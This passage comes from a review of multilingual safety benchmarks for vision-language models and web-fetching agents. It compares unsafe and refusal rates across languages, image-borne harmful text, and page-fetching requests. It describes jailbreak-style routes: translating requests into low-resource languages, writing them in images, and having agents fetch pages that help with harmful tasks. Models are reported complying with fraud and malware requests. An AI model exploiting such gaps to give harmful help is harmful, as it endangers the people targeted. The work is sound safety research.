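Qwen3-VL had much more extensive training. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers started from the multilingual language model Qwen3 and a different vision encoder, SigLIP-2, and trained all the parts together on about two trillion tokens. They generated around 30 million samples of text in images to teach the model to read more languages, and it reached an accuracy above 70% in 32 of the 39 languages they tested. Much of the other training material was less linguistically diverse. For example, the image captions were mostly in Chinese and English.

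### Requests typed as text

The table gives the main unsafe rates as percentages. Malik and colleagues averaged them over three runs and tested PALO and PARROT only in the languages each model supports.

| Request | PALO | PARROT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, high-resource languages | 24–33 | 24–33 | 3 (English) |
| Text, other languages | 4 (Urdu), 6 (Bengali) | 11 (Turkish) | 13 (Hindi), 16 (Bengali) |
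| English writing in an image | up to 35 | up to 39 | 5–16 |
| Bengali, Hindi or Urdu writing in an image | 0–4 | – | 5–16 |

The 24 to 33% range covers English and Chinese for both models, and Spanish and French for PALO. The 5 to 16% range covers every combination of prompt and writing that Qwen3-VL received.

PALO's unsafe rate was lowest in Urdu, but its refusal rate was also very low in the languages with few unsafe answers. Most of its Urdu answers were therefore neither harmful nor refusals. If PALO had recognised the harm and acted on it, it should have refused more often in the languages where it gave fewer unsafe answers.

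Suppose that PALO understood every English request and complied equally often with the requests it understood in each language. Its unsafe rate would then fall from 24–33% in English to 4% in Urdu only if it understood 12 to 17% of the Urdu requests. To match its unsafe rate in Bengali, it would have to understand 18 to 25% of the Bengali requests.

By similar arithmetic, failure to understand the requests was an unlikely explanation for Grok's lower unsafe rate in Bengali, because Grok writes the language well. That explanation is quite plausible for PALO. In the 2023 MultiJail tests, about three quarters of Vicuna's Bengali answers were invalid. PALO's later training taught it some Bengali, but mainly for talking about pictures.

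Maaz and colleagues' own tests complicate the explanation. They asked PALO 60 questions about 24 images in each language. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 64.2 in English, 55.7 in Chinese, 55.3 in Urdu and 51.7 in Bengali. On this measure PALO is about as good in Urdu as in Chinese, yet its unsafe rate was 4% in Urdu and at least 24% in Chinese. A model that fails to understand five out of six requests in Urdu shouldn't score this well in the language.

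To reconcile the results, Malik and colleagues suggest that a question about a picture can be answered mostly from the picture, but a harmful request with a black image requires the model to use knowledge of the subject, in a language with almost no pretraining text. This is reasonable, and the Chinese comparison fits, since Llama 2 was trained on at least some Chinese. It also changes the diagnosis somewhat, because a model that can't retrieve or express the relevant knowledge in Urdu may still have understood what the user wanted.

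The black image is another possible cause. PALO learned its newer languages almost entirely from conversations about images. When it is given a picture with an Urdu sentence it only partly understands, it may just describe the picture. Testing it without an image would show whether it does better.

### Refusals, harmful answers and confused ones

Malik and colleagues colour-code their sample answers. Green marks refusals and red marks harmful help. Yellow marks answers that neither refuse nor give harmful help, and these are the evidence for safety-by-failure.

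When given a typed request about tax evasion, the model refused in English and offered advice in Russian. In Bengali and Urdu, it kept repeating a sentence about a dark or black picture. In Hindi, it described a large black dog and explained how to catch it safely. The Russian answer mentioned not being caught, so the Hindi request probably did too. The model seems to have picked up the ideas of steps and catching but missed the taxes, so it understood far too little to recognise the harm.

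Other yellow answers were quite different. Asked in Arabic about breaking into a bank account, the model disclaimed responsibility, said it would give some tips anyway, and then got stuck repeating a phrase about transferring currencies. In two Turkish answers, one about the bank account and one about political violence, the model also started to help before the answer broke down. In a Chinese answer, it repeated a heading for steps on piracy and hijacking but never gave any.

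In these cases the model evidently knew what the user wanted and didn't refuse. Only its poor writing prevented a more harmful answer. In Han and colleagues' terms, this is closer to an alignment gap than to a comprehension gap. Malik and colleagues recognise the difference, noting that the model starts to respond without refusing. But these answers also count as safe, so the unsafe rate doesn't distinguish models that couldn't understand the request from models that understood it but couldn't finish an answer.

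A model that misses the harm in a Bengali request might learn to refuse once it understands Bengali better. But if a model already agrees to harmful requests in Turkish and then becomes incoherent, better Turkish alone would make it dangerous.

When a model misunderstands a question, its answer also isn't always counted as safe. Asked in Arabic about blurred vision and eye pain, the model misread the question and gave a useless answer, blaming clouds and fog in the sky. Malik and colleagues include this among examples in which a refusal in English becomes an unsafe or permissive answer in another language.

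PALO and PARROT's refusals did sometimes carry over from English to other languages. The sample answers include clear refusals in Chinese to help sell fake COVID-19 treatments and to plan political violence, and a refusal in Russian to write racial insults. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the outcomes and didn't count how many yellow answers were nonsense, how many described an imaginary picture, and how many had begun to comply. Such a count would show how much of the low unsafe rate came from the models failing to understand the requests.

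### Requests written in an image

PALO and PARROT often followed harmful requests when the writing in the image was in English. When the same requests were written in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu, PALO's unsafe rate dropped to between 0 and 4%. Both models also refused almost none of the non-English requests. Malik and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder couldn't read the writing, as one would expect of an encoder trained mainly on English captions.

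The sample answers to writing laid over a generated picture support this, with some complications. In one set, the request is again about tax evasion, written over a picture of a city street. The English answer helped with the request. The Russian and Arabic answers showed no sign that the model had read it. The Russian answer described red buses and people on the pavement and said the image contained no text, while the Arabic answer described a crowded restaurant.

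The Turkish answer in the same set correctly reported that the text in the image was about tax evasion, then went back to describing the bus. The model treated the words as part of the scene and neither helped nor refused. The Chinese answer gave advice on secretly watching people in a city, a different harm from the one requested, probably because the model had misread the writing.

Across the whole benchmark, the results with generated pictures follow the same pattern as those with writing alone. PALO and PARROT gave many more unsafe answers when the writing was in English than when it was in other languages, and they rarely refused requests written in those other languages. The picture could reveal the harm to a model that can't read the words, but it contributed little in the original English tests. LLaVA's unsafe rate was 45% with a generated picture alone, 72% with writing alone and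 72% with both, so a model that can't read the writing misses most of the request. Lingua-SafetyBench, another multilingual benchmark, examines pairings of images and text in more detail.

A further experiment suggests that the images test more than the vision encoder. Malik and colleagues kept the writing in its original language but asked the accompanying harmless question in English. Unsafe rates rose in several languages. The image was as hard to read as before, so if the vision encoder had been unable to read it, an English question shouldn't have helped. At least some of the earlier failures must have come from the language model, which hadn't properly understood the harmless question.

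Part of the rise may have another explanation. In the scenarios on law, money and health, a model might answer the English question with general advice without reading the image, and the judge could mark that advice as unsafe because it lacks a disclaimer. The results by scenario would help to rule this out.

The text version doesn't isolate the language model either, because the image encoder can affect how a model handles typed text. Sun and colleagues gave Chinese prompts to two versions of a LLaVA-style model, one with the usual CLIP encoder and one with an encoder trained on Chinese captions. The first struggled with the prompts and mixed English into its answers, while the second understood them and answered in Chinese. Every typed request in Malik and colleagues' tests came with a black image, so the encoder may have affected those results too.

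The simplest check would be to ask each model to copy out the writing in the image and then, in a separate prompt, to explain the request. This would distinguish a problem reading the image, where the model can't copy the Urdu, from a problem with the language, where it copies the Urdu correctly but can't explain it.

PALO's rates of unsafe answers are also puzzlingly low. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to English writing 72% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests, but PALO, which shares its design and its Vicuna language model, reached at most 35%. A smaller judge model doesn't obviously explain the gap, because *VLSBench* (2024) replaced GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini and reported results for LLaVA-1.5-7B close to the original ones. The changed judging instructions or PALO's additional training might explain it. Whatever the cause, Malik and colleagues' rates are safer to compare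 with each other than with rates from other studies.

### What Qwen3-VL adds

Qwen3-VL reverses the order of the languages in the text results. English is its safest language, with an unsafe rate of 3%, compared with 16% in Bengali. PALO's unsafe rate is at least eight times Qwen3-VL's in English but less than half of it in Bengali. In the Stanford study, by contrast, about a third of the commercial model versions were least safe in English.

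This is the strongest evidence in the study that PALO's low rates were misleading. If the only difference were that Qwen3-VL had more safety training, it should have done better than PALO in every language. Something must have made it more likely to give harmful help in Bengali, and the obvious explanation is that it understands Bengali better and can write it. Malik and colleagues similarly note that the more capable model needs the most improvement in the languages where PALO looked safest.

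They go further, however, and say that the comparison confirms shallow multilingual training as the cause of safety-by-failure. By shallow, they mean adding languages only in the last stage of training, as PALO and PARROT do, instead of throughout. The comparison can't establish this because Qwen3-VL differs from the other two in too many ways:

- It has a newer language model that knew many more languages from the start.
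- Its vision encoder is different, and the developers trained it further together with the rest of the model.
- It had millions of practice examples for reading text in images, so its results with writing might come from these alone.
- Its developers filtered potentially harmful answers out of the training data and used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its answers. The training recipes for PALO and PARROT contain no step aimed at safety.
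- Qwen3-VL comes in sizes from 2 to 235 billion parameters, and Malik and colleagues don't give the size of the version they tested.

Isolating the effect of depth would require training the same language model and vision encoder twice, with the same safety training and the same amount of text per language both times, varying only the stage at which the languages are introduced. Nobody has done this for these models. PALO and PARROT show that safety-by-failure can occur with late multilingual training, but they don't show that earlier training prevents it.

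The results with writing in images are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate was between 5% and 16% for every combination of languages and did not collapse as PALO's did. Its refusal rate was between 4% and 21%. Malik and colleagues call this substantial and take it as a sign that the model reads the harmful words, understands them and refuses.

Qwen3-VL's highest unsafe rate and highest refusal rate add up to 37%, so in every combination at least 63% of its answers were neither unsafe nor refusals. Where the refusal rate was 4%, the share was at least 80%. When PALO and PARROT gave few unsafe answers and few refusals, the researchers concluded that the models had missed the harm. By the same reasoning, Qwen3-VL may often have missed it too.

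Some of the remaining answers were probably sensible. Nearly a quarter of the benchmark's questions (406) are about law, money or health, and a helpful answer to one of these counts as safe, though not as a refusal, if it includes a disclaimer and a warning. Qwen3-VL may also have steered users towards something harmless without openly declining, as models did in several languages in the governments' joint test, or described the image, as PALO and PARROT did. The published results don't show how common each kind of answer was. They also don't include refusal rates for Qwen3-VL's answers to typed requests, where the comparison with PALO matters most.

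Malik and colleagues did not test any of the three models on harmless requests as a control, so some of the refusals may also have been unrelated to harm.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The study covers only open models, and two of the three share LLaVA's design. The judging was automatic, so its standards may vary between languages and cultures, and the researchers say human evaluation would make the results more reliable. They also say they can't fully separate a model's knowledge of a language, its ability to read an image and its decision about safety. They call for experiments on the vision encoder, the connecting network and the language model to find out where a failure begins.

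## Harm in the picture or harm in the words: Lingua-SafetyBench

Malik and colleagues put the harm in either the typed request or the image and left the other almost empty. But people who send a picture to an assistant usually ask about something in it, so *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmful request with an image on the same subject and varies which of the two carries most of the harm. On average, models gave unsafe answers more often in English and Chinese than in eight other languages when the harm was mostly in the image, and less often when it was mostly in the text.

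Lingua-SafetyBench proposes that a model must understand a harmful image before it can give harmful help with it, and that models do this best in English and Chinese. Harmful text is easier to understand in every language, so the paper attributes the differences between languages on text mostly to uneven refusal training. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test comprehension separately, and other multilingual image tests only partly support it.

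### Building 100,440 pairs

The benchmark contains 100,440 image-question pairs in Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. The pairs cover eight kinds of harm, including fraud, malware, hate speech and physical harm.

In 49,440 of the pairs, the harm is mainly in the image, and the question looks innocent by itself. For example, one question asks what the laboratory containers in a picture are typically used for, and the picture suggests drug production. These pairs are split equally among three types of image: a photograph or photo-like picture, a short harmful phrase in black letters on white, and the picture above the phrase. About 43% of these pairs come from MM-SafetyBench and 16% from VLGuard, another English safety set. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote the questions and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 made the pictures.

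In the other 51,000 pairs, the question is openly harmful and the image shows a harmless scene related to it, such as an office for a question about fraud. About two thirds of these pairs are new, and most of the rest come from XSafety.

Shi and colleagues built everything in English first. When the harm was in the text, they translated the question and kept the image. When the harm was in the image, they translated the question and the phrase written in the image, then redrew the phrase in a font suited to each script, with Arabic running right to left. A picture without writing therefore stayed the same in all ten languages.

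Lingua-SafetyBench started with 145,440 candidate image-text pairs, dropped 45,000 and corrected 18,563 of those it kept. At least two people with a good command of the language reviewed each pair, and a pair stayed in only if they agreed. Among other things, they checked that the writing was legible and whether the harm was mainly in the image or the text. They agreed least often on where the harm was, though still 92.7% of the time.

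The main tests used 11 open models with up to 12 billion parameters: Gemma-3, InternVL3.5, Llama-3.2-V, MiniCPM-V-4.5 and seven models from three versions of Qwen-VL. A further round tested three stronger models: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Google's Gemini-3.

GPT-5 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. It agreed with human annotators on 93.4% of 3,840 answers, and agreement ranged from 95.8% in English to 91.4% in Finnish. GPT-5 read the question in English and the model's answer, but it didn't see the image. When the harm was in the image, the question was innocent, so GPT-5 had to detect the harm from the answer alone. A vague answer that helped with what the image showed could easily have passed as safe.

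This makes one of the study's main comparisons doubtful. The average unsafe rate was 47.2% for harm in the text and 32.3% for harm in the image, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the models are more vulnerable to harmful text. Some of that difference may come from the judge. The choice of questions also affects the rates. InternVL3.5 gave unsafe answers to about 5% of the openly harmful questions from VLGuard and more than 60% of the newly written ones. Comparisons between languages are more reliable because each language has the same set of questions.

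### Opposite gaps for images and text

Shi and colleagues count only English and Chinese as high-resource. The other group includes French, German, Japanese and Spanish, which have far more text available than Bengali or Swahili. The results therefore compare English and Chinese with other mostly well-supported languages, and may not apply to languages that models barely know.

The table shows unsafe rates in per cent. The Qwen rows average over two or three sizes of model.

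| Model | Harm in image: English and Chinese | Harm in image: other eight | Harm in text: English and Chinese | Harm in text: other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 28.9 | 24.8 | 36.4 | 29.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 33.3 | 29.2 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.2-V | 24.8 | 22.2 | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8 | 37.4 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
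| Qwen3-VL | 26.4 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 35.7 |
| Average | 34.4 | 31.7 | 44.1 | 47.9 |

The average gaps are small, at 2.7 points for images and 3.8 for text. They are in opposite directions, so they almost cancel out in the unsafe rate for the whole benchmark, which was 39.3% in English and Chinese and 40.0% in the other languages. From those totals alone, language would seem hardly to matter.

Two of the seven rows don't fit the pattern. Qwen3-VL was less safe in the other languages even when the harm was in the image. Gemma-3 was 7 points safer in the other languages even when the harm was in the text. Gemma may be more cautious in general outside English and Chinese. On translated questions that sound risky but are harmless, it refused 5.3% in the other languages and 2.0% in English and Chinese. This difference was under one point for most of the models, so general caution probably has little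 effect on their results.

The pattern held when Shi and colleagues relabelled the answers with Qwen-Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, and the average gaps were slightly larger. It also mostly held for InternVL3.5, Llama-3.2-V and MiniCPM-V-4.5 when the questions were split by their three sources. The image gap had the same direction in all nine combinations of model and source, and the text gap did in eight. The exception was Llama on the XSafety questions.

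Results for individual languages are less consistent. For Qwen2-VL-7B, English (44.4%) and Chinese (43.3%) had the highest unsafe rates when the harm was in the image, and Arabic had the lowest (29.3%). When the harm was in the text, Finnish had by far the highest rate (77.2%), but Russian (58.7%) was slightly safer than English (60.5%), and Spanish (61.1%) was safer than Chinese (63.4%). For this model, the text gap comes more from Finnish, Arabic and a few other languages than from a general divide between two groups of languages.

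Across all 11 models, English had the lowest unsafe rate (37.5%) and Finnish the highest (44.0%). Norwegian was also among the lowest. Shi and colleagues suspect that English is safer because of better refusal training, and that Norwegian only looks safer because the models follow Norwegian instructions poorly. They don't test this, and their explanation for Norwegian doesn't show why the same weakness didn't lower the rate in Finnish.

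### Did the models fail to read the images?

Shi and colleagues illustrate their explanation with two requests about malware. When the harm was in the image, a model read the English version and gave harmful help, but it misread the Arabic version and answered a different question. When the harm was in the text, the model refused in English and complied in Arabic. These examples show that both patterns occur, but not how often.

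The unsafe rates give a rough estimate of how much misunderstanding the explanation requires. If the models understood harmful text equally well in both groups of languages, they were about 9% more willing to comply in the eight languages other than English and Chinese (47.9 against 44.1). If they were also 9% more willing when the harm was in an image, they would have to miss the harm in about 15% of the images they would have understood in English or Chinese. That much misreading is believable, particularly for writing in Arabic or Japanese.

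The three types of image could be used to check this. A picture without writing is the same in every language, so the gap should be small there and wider for images with writing. Shi and colleagues report the types only as averages over all ten languages, so checking this would require figures split by language. The averages are 21.2% unsafe for pictures alone, 35.5% for writing alone and 40.1% for both together, and all seven rows of the main table follow this order. The researchers conclude that written words make the harm easier for a model to grasp, but in the new material the questions differ too, because GPT-5 wrote one for the picture and another for the writing.

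The study doesn't measure whether models understand or refuse harmful requests. It reports a refusal rate only for harmless questions. A safe label could mean that the model refused, misread the image, or gave a sensible answer to a question that looked harmless. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the model separately what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate a model's ability from its safety training.

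A separate reading test would have helped. *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes such a test in ten languages. Each image contains 20 lines of meaningless words in shrinking letters. The words don't form sentences, so the model can't guess them from context. The score depends on the first line the model gets wrong. With scores like these for each language, researchers could check whether the models that read Arabic worst also look safest in it.

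One experiment with Gemini-3 comes closer to testing whether a model recognises harm. Shi and colleagues asked the model whether its own answers contained harmful content and replaced those it flagged with a refusal. Its unsafe rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% in English and Chinese and from 25.3% to 19.7% in the other languages, so most of the unsafe answers passed its own check. But recognising harm in an answer differs from recognising it in a request, and Gemini may also have disagreed with GPT-5 about what counts as harmful.

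### Newer and larger Qwen models

The overall unsafe rate of the Qwen models fell with each version, from 53.8% for Qwen2-VL to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. Larger models were also usually safer. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the rate was 54.8% with 3 billion parameters and 38.2% with 7 billion.

Between Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the unsafe rate for harmful text fell by 65% in English and Chinese and by 49% in the other languages. The gap between the two groups grew from 2.5 points to 7.0 and then to 11.9. Measured with Qwen-Guard, the gap widened almost as much, from 3.8 points to 12.7.

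Model size had a similar but less certain effect. Within each version, using a larger model cut the unsafe rate by a greater percentage in English and Chinese than in the other languages. For Qwen3-VL, the difference was 13.5 percentage points according to GPT-5's labels but only 5.5 according to Qwen-Guard's. For Qwen2-VL, it was 3.7 or 1.1 points, depending on the judge.

The results for harmful images were more unexpected. In the eight other languages, the unsafe rate rose slightly from 35.9% with Qwen2-VL to 37.4% with Qwen2.5-VL, then fell to 29.8% with Qwen3-VL. In English and Chinese, it fell with each version, to 26.4%. These figures fit Shi and colleagues' warning that better reading will expose risks that misreading now hides. If Qwen3-VL can read most of the images in every language, weaker refusal outside English and Chinese should appear with harmful images as it does with harmful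 text. Malik and colleagues' tests are consistent with this, since Qwen3-VL was safest in English there too. But the developers changed much else between versions, so better reading is only one possible cause.

The text gap looks worse in the stronger models, while the image results are inconclusive. Gemini-3 gave unsafe answers to 14.7% of the harmful texts in English and Chinese and 28.1% in the other languages. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 14.3% and 34.7%. With harmful images, all three models were slightly less safe in English and Chinese, by 2 to 5 points. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 3,000 pairs, with only 300 harmful images in English and Chinese combined. With 300 images, a rate near 25% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The image gaps could therefore be due to chance, but the text gaps for Gemini-3 and Qwen3-VL-32B are far too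 large for that.

### What a relevant picture adds

If the harm is in the text and the picture is harmless, the picture might seem not to matter. Shi and colleagues checked this by giving InternVL3.5, Llama-3.2-V and MiniCPM-V-4.5 the same harmful questions with no image, with an image of random noise, and with the original picture. The average unsafe rates, in per cent, were:

| Image | English and Chinese | Other eight |
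|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 28.2 |
| Random noise | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Relevant picture | 43.8 | 47.9 |

The relevant picture more than doubled the unsafe rate in English and Chinese. Random noise, which contains no information about the request, produced over 60% of that rise. Malik and colleagues paired all their typed requests with a black image. Black isn't noise and their models were different, but the black image may not have been neutral either.

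The rates without an image need some caution because GPT-5 had rewritten many of the questions to refer to the picture. Without it, the model was asked about something it couldn't see, and some of the "safe" answers may only have pointed out that there was no picture. The true effect of adding a picture could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

A relevant picture may also help a model understand the question. For example, a model that only partly understands a Finnish question about fraud could infer the rest from a picture of forms on a desk. Replacing noise with the relevant picture raised the unsafe rate by 9.4 points in English and Chinese and by 11.7 points in the other eight languages. This small difference is consistent with the picture helping more in languages the model understands less well.

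Pairing therefore shows how models behave when people ask about a picture, including effects that appear only when image and text are combined. It can't show which of the two the model relied on. Putting the harm in only one place makes a failure easier to trace. If a model ignores a harmful phrase that appears only in the image, it either couldn't read the phrase or didn't understand it. But few people send an assistant a black rectangle with their question, and a model may respond to how unusual the input is.

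*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) compares the two more cleanly. Its prompts pair text and images that are harmful only in combination, such as a question about whether to take "this" on a plane beside a photograph of a gun. The text-only version replaces "this" with the name of the object, so the request is complete without the picture. In English, the open model MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with images and 2.5% of the text versions. The share of answers that were harmless only because the model had missed the danger also fell, from 9.0% to 2.3%, so the model both understood the written requests better and handled them more safely.

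### Harmful images in other multilingual tests

Röttger and colleagues also translated their prompts into ten languages and had native speakers label the answers. They call an answer "safe by accident" if it is harmless but shows no sign that the model recognised the danger. Lingua-SafetyBench doesn't have this label, which can show differences between languages that unsafe rates miss. MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the prompts in both English and Arabic, but another 5.0% of its answers were safe by accident in English, compared with 82.0% in Arabic.

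The Hindi results show that poor understanding can also make a model less safe. MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 36.5% of the Hindi prompts, largely because it tended to begin with "yes", and a further 56.0% of its answers were safe by accident. All the translated prompts in this test ask "Should I ...?", so a "yes" given without understanding the question is enough to count as unsafe. Many of Shi and colleagues' questions need a more detailed answer to be harmful, so a model that misunderstands them is more likely to look safe. GPT-4o, the only other model in the multilingual test, gave no unsafe answers in any language.

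*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) added Japanese to the same test and had people rate separately whether each answer was safe and whether the model had recognised the image. Five models were each given 80 prompts, and they clearly failed to recognise the image in 38 of their answers. Of those 38 answers, 25 were harmless but useless, 4 were safe and useful, and 9 were unsafe, for example because they recommended a dangerous action other than the one the user had asked about.

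The unsafe rate was 24% among the misread images, compared with roughly 11% overall. Misreading probably didn't cause all of the difference, since nearly half the failures came from InternVL3, whose overall unsafe rate was also 24%. Still, there is no sign that misreading made the models safer. Shi and colleagues' explanation depends on misread images leading mostly to harmless answers. In Japanese, about three quarters of them did, which was too few to lower the unsafe rate.

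The Japanese results also differ on the effect of adding an image. Across the five models, the unsafe rate was about 11% with or without an image, but the share of good answers fell from about 67% to 48% when there was one. The study designs probably explain much of this difference. Noe and colleagues replace a word with an image, so the model has to work out what the user means, whereas Shi and colleagues add an image to a harmful question that is already complete.

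Noe and colleagues also compared Japanese with English, though only one person rated the English answers. Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate rose from 3.8% in English to 10.0% in Japanese, and InternVL3's rose from 11.2% to 23.8%. The Qwen3-VL result agrees with Lingua-SafetyBench, but the InternVL3 result is in the opposite direction, although the two studies tested different versions of InternVL and each rate here comes from only 80 answers. Usefulness changed more than safety. The share of good answers from Qwen3-VL fell from 96% in English to 48% in Japanese, mostly because the Japanese answers were safe but unhelpful.

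Korean results are also evidence against a general rule that harmful images are less effective outside the best-resourced languages. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) compared the English version of MM-SafetyBench with a Korean version adapted to local culture, and found an unsafe rate of 29.4% in English and 38.2% in Korean. Cultural adaptation may explain only a small part of this difference, because it added 2.7 points to the unsafe rate for translated prompts in a separate test of Qwen3-VL-8B.

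Kim and colleagues report refusals as well as unsafe answers, which helps explain the unsafe rates. On their general Korean set, GPT-5 nano refused 60.6% of the requests and gave unsafe answers to 13.3%. Ministral-3 8B refused only 8.1% and gave unsafe answers to 39.6%, so at least half of its responses were neither refusals nor unsafe answers. Larger models were slightly less safe in Korean, contrary to the trend in Lingua-SafetyBench. From the 8- to the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the unsafe rate rose from 35.1% to 37.3% while refusals fell from 30.0% to 21.1%.

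## Agents that fetch web pages: comprehension tested separately from the answer

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy tested ten models that can open web pages, in seven languages. They used a separate prompt to ask each model what the person making a harmful request wanted, whereas the multilingual image tests mostly inferred comprehension from the model's answer. Outside English, the small open models often didn't understand the requests, which helps explain why they gave harmful answers less often than in English. The closed commercial models understood most of the non-English requests and gave harmful help more often than in English.

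### Two decisions about one request

Each test request asks the model to open a page at a given web address and use it to carry out a harmful task. The model has one tool, which fetches pages, and an English instruction to consider whether the request is appropriate and safe before using the tool. The model first decides whether to fetch the page, a decision the researchers call tool admission. If it fetches the page, it receives the text and has to decide how to answer. A model can therefore stop a harmful request either by declining to fetch the page or by refusing after reading it.

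Fetching a page does no harm by itself, and a careful person might also look at one before deciding. It matters because it tends to be followed by more unsafe answers. In the same group's earlier English-only study, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), eight open models gave unsafe answers to 28.7% of harmful requests without a page and 47.1% when the request told them to fetch one.

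In another version, the model fetched the page for a harmless request and received the harmful one only afterwards. Its answers were slightly less harmful, averaging 2.44 instead of 2.66 on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full help). Nawal and colleagues call this difference *commitment bias*, meaning that a model that has acted on a harmful request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse it. They found the bias in seven of the eight open models and five of six closed ones.

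For the multilingual study, they took 296 harmful tasks from the same collection, each with a page that directly helps with the task. They saved a copy of every page so that all the models would read the same text. The models fall into three groups:

- four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: two versions of Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B
- two open models with 27 and 31 billion parameters: Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B
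- four closed models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1

The study covers English, two languages it treats as higher-resource (Chinese and Hindi), and four it treats as lower-resource (Swahili, Haitian Creole, Lao and Igbo). mC4, a large public collection of web text, has 39 billion tokens of Chinese but only 1 billion of Swahili and 0.09 billion of Igbo.

The researchers changed the language of one part of the exchange at a time. In one experiment, they translated the request and left the page in English. In another, they translated only the page. In a third, they again translated only the page, but also told the model which language to answer in.

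### More fetching outside English

When the researchers translated the request, average admission rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% across the other six languages. It rose 7 points in Chinese, 11 in Hindi, 19 in Swahili, and between 27 and 31 in Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole. All ten models fetched more often in each of the four lower-resource languages. In Chinese and Hindi, nine did, while Claude Sonnet 4 fetched about 5 points less often.

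These averages include 80 tasks that ask for copyrighted text, such as a passage from a book. Models fetched the page for 88.2% of those even in English, so there was little room for a rise. Without them, admission in per cent was:

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14B | 48.5 | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| Open, 27–31B | 11.6 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Closed | 24.9 | 26.6 | 60.2 |

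The closed models were almost as selective in Chinese and Hindi as in English, but they fetched web pages more than twice as often in the lower-resource languages.

To check whether models simply fetch more pages outside English, whatever the request, the researchers replaced the harmful task with a request to summarise the same page and tested eight of the models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. The closed models fetched the page for 95.5% of these harmless requests in English and 95.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% to 73.3%. The gap between harmless and harmful requests therefore shrank from 56.5 points in English to 22.0 in Igbo. In the small models it shrank from 35.5 points to 1.4, and in Igbo they fetched nearly every page whether the request was harmful or harmless.

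The closed models already fetched the page for 95.5% of harmless requests in English. That rate had little room to rise, so this control might not show a general increase in fetching. For harmful requests, the odds that a closed model would fetch the page were about 4.3 times as high in Igbo as in English. The same increase in odds would have raised the rate for harmless requests to about 99%. It stayed at 95%, which suggests that the closed models became less selective, though this conclusion depends on a difference of only a few percentage points.

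Poor translation could also increase fetching by making a harmful request sound innocent. Three judge models unanimously accepted only 202 of the 296 Igbo translations. On those 202, average admission was still 23.3 points higher than in English, compared with 27.5 points higher on the full set.

The researchers also translated the requests back into English before giving them to the closed models. Admission for the Igbo set fell from 73.3% to 50.0%, still above the 39.1% for the original English. Roughly a third of the rise in Igbo may come from wording that changed in translation, either into Igbo or back into English, and the rest from the language itself. For Hindi, the closed models' admission rose by only 4.3 points, and by 1.0 with a different translator.

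The pattern doesn't depend on the user supplying a web address. When the request only told the closed models to consult the web, they tried to fetch something for 14.9% of the English requests, 23.9% of the Hindi ones and 57.9% of the Igbo ones. Some of the extra fetches in Igbo were for news or safety pages. The share of requests with a fetch that pursued the harmful task was 14.8% in English and 46.0% in Igbo.

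### The language of the page and of the answer

Translating only the page had no consistent effect. When the request was in English and the fetched page was translated, the small models' unsafe rate was on average 0.9 points lower than with an English page, and the closed models' was 3.1 points lower. This comparison excludes the two 27–31B models because they were run with different length limits. The closed models still wrote more than 94% of their answers in English, so for them this experiment mainly tested the effect of the language they read.

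The third experiment did change what the models wrote. The researchers told each model to answer either in English or in the language of the page, which was Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. In 1,448 cases, a closed model fetched the page under both instructions and gave two answers that the judge could score. The judge rated 50.3% of the English answers unsafe, compared with 57.4% of the answers in the page's language.

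Most of this increase came from Chinese and Hindi, where the unsafe rate rose from 51.9% to 64.2%. In Igbo and Swahili together it rose only from 48.5% to 49.9%, because a 21.7-point fall for GPT-4.1 in Swahili offset increases in the other three models. When the researchers translated the answers into English and scored them again, the overall unsafe rate was 56.3% instead of 57.4%, so the judge's errors in reading other languages don't seem to have caused the overall increase.

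Every request in this experiment was in English, and the closed models understand English requests almost perfectly, so misunderstanding the request can't explain why they gave more harmful help in Chinese and Hindi. Refusals fell from 35.6% to 27.8% of answers in Chinese and from 36.6% to 26.6% in Hindi. Across the four languages, 183 answers became harmful when the model switched from English, and 95 of those had been refusals in English.

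Other answers changed for a less worrying reason. When they had to answer in English, some models declined because the page was in another language, and they stopped giving this excuse once they had to answer in that language. In Swahili, refusals rose from 30.6% to 48.3%, so answering in a language other than English doesn't always weaken refusal.

### Asking the models what the request wants

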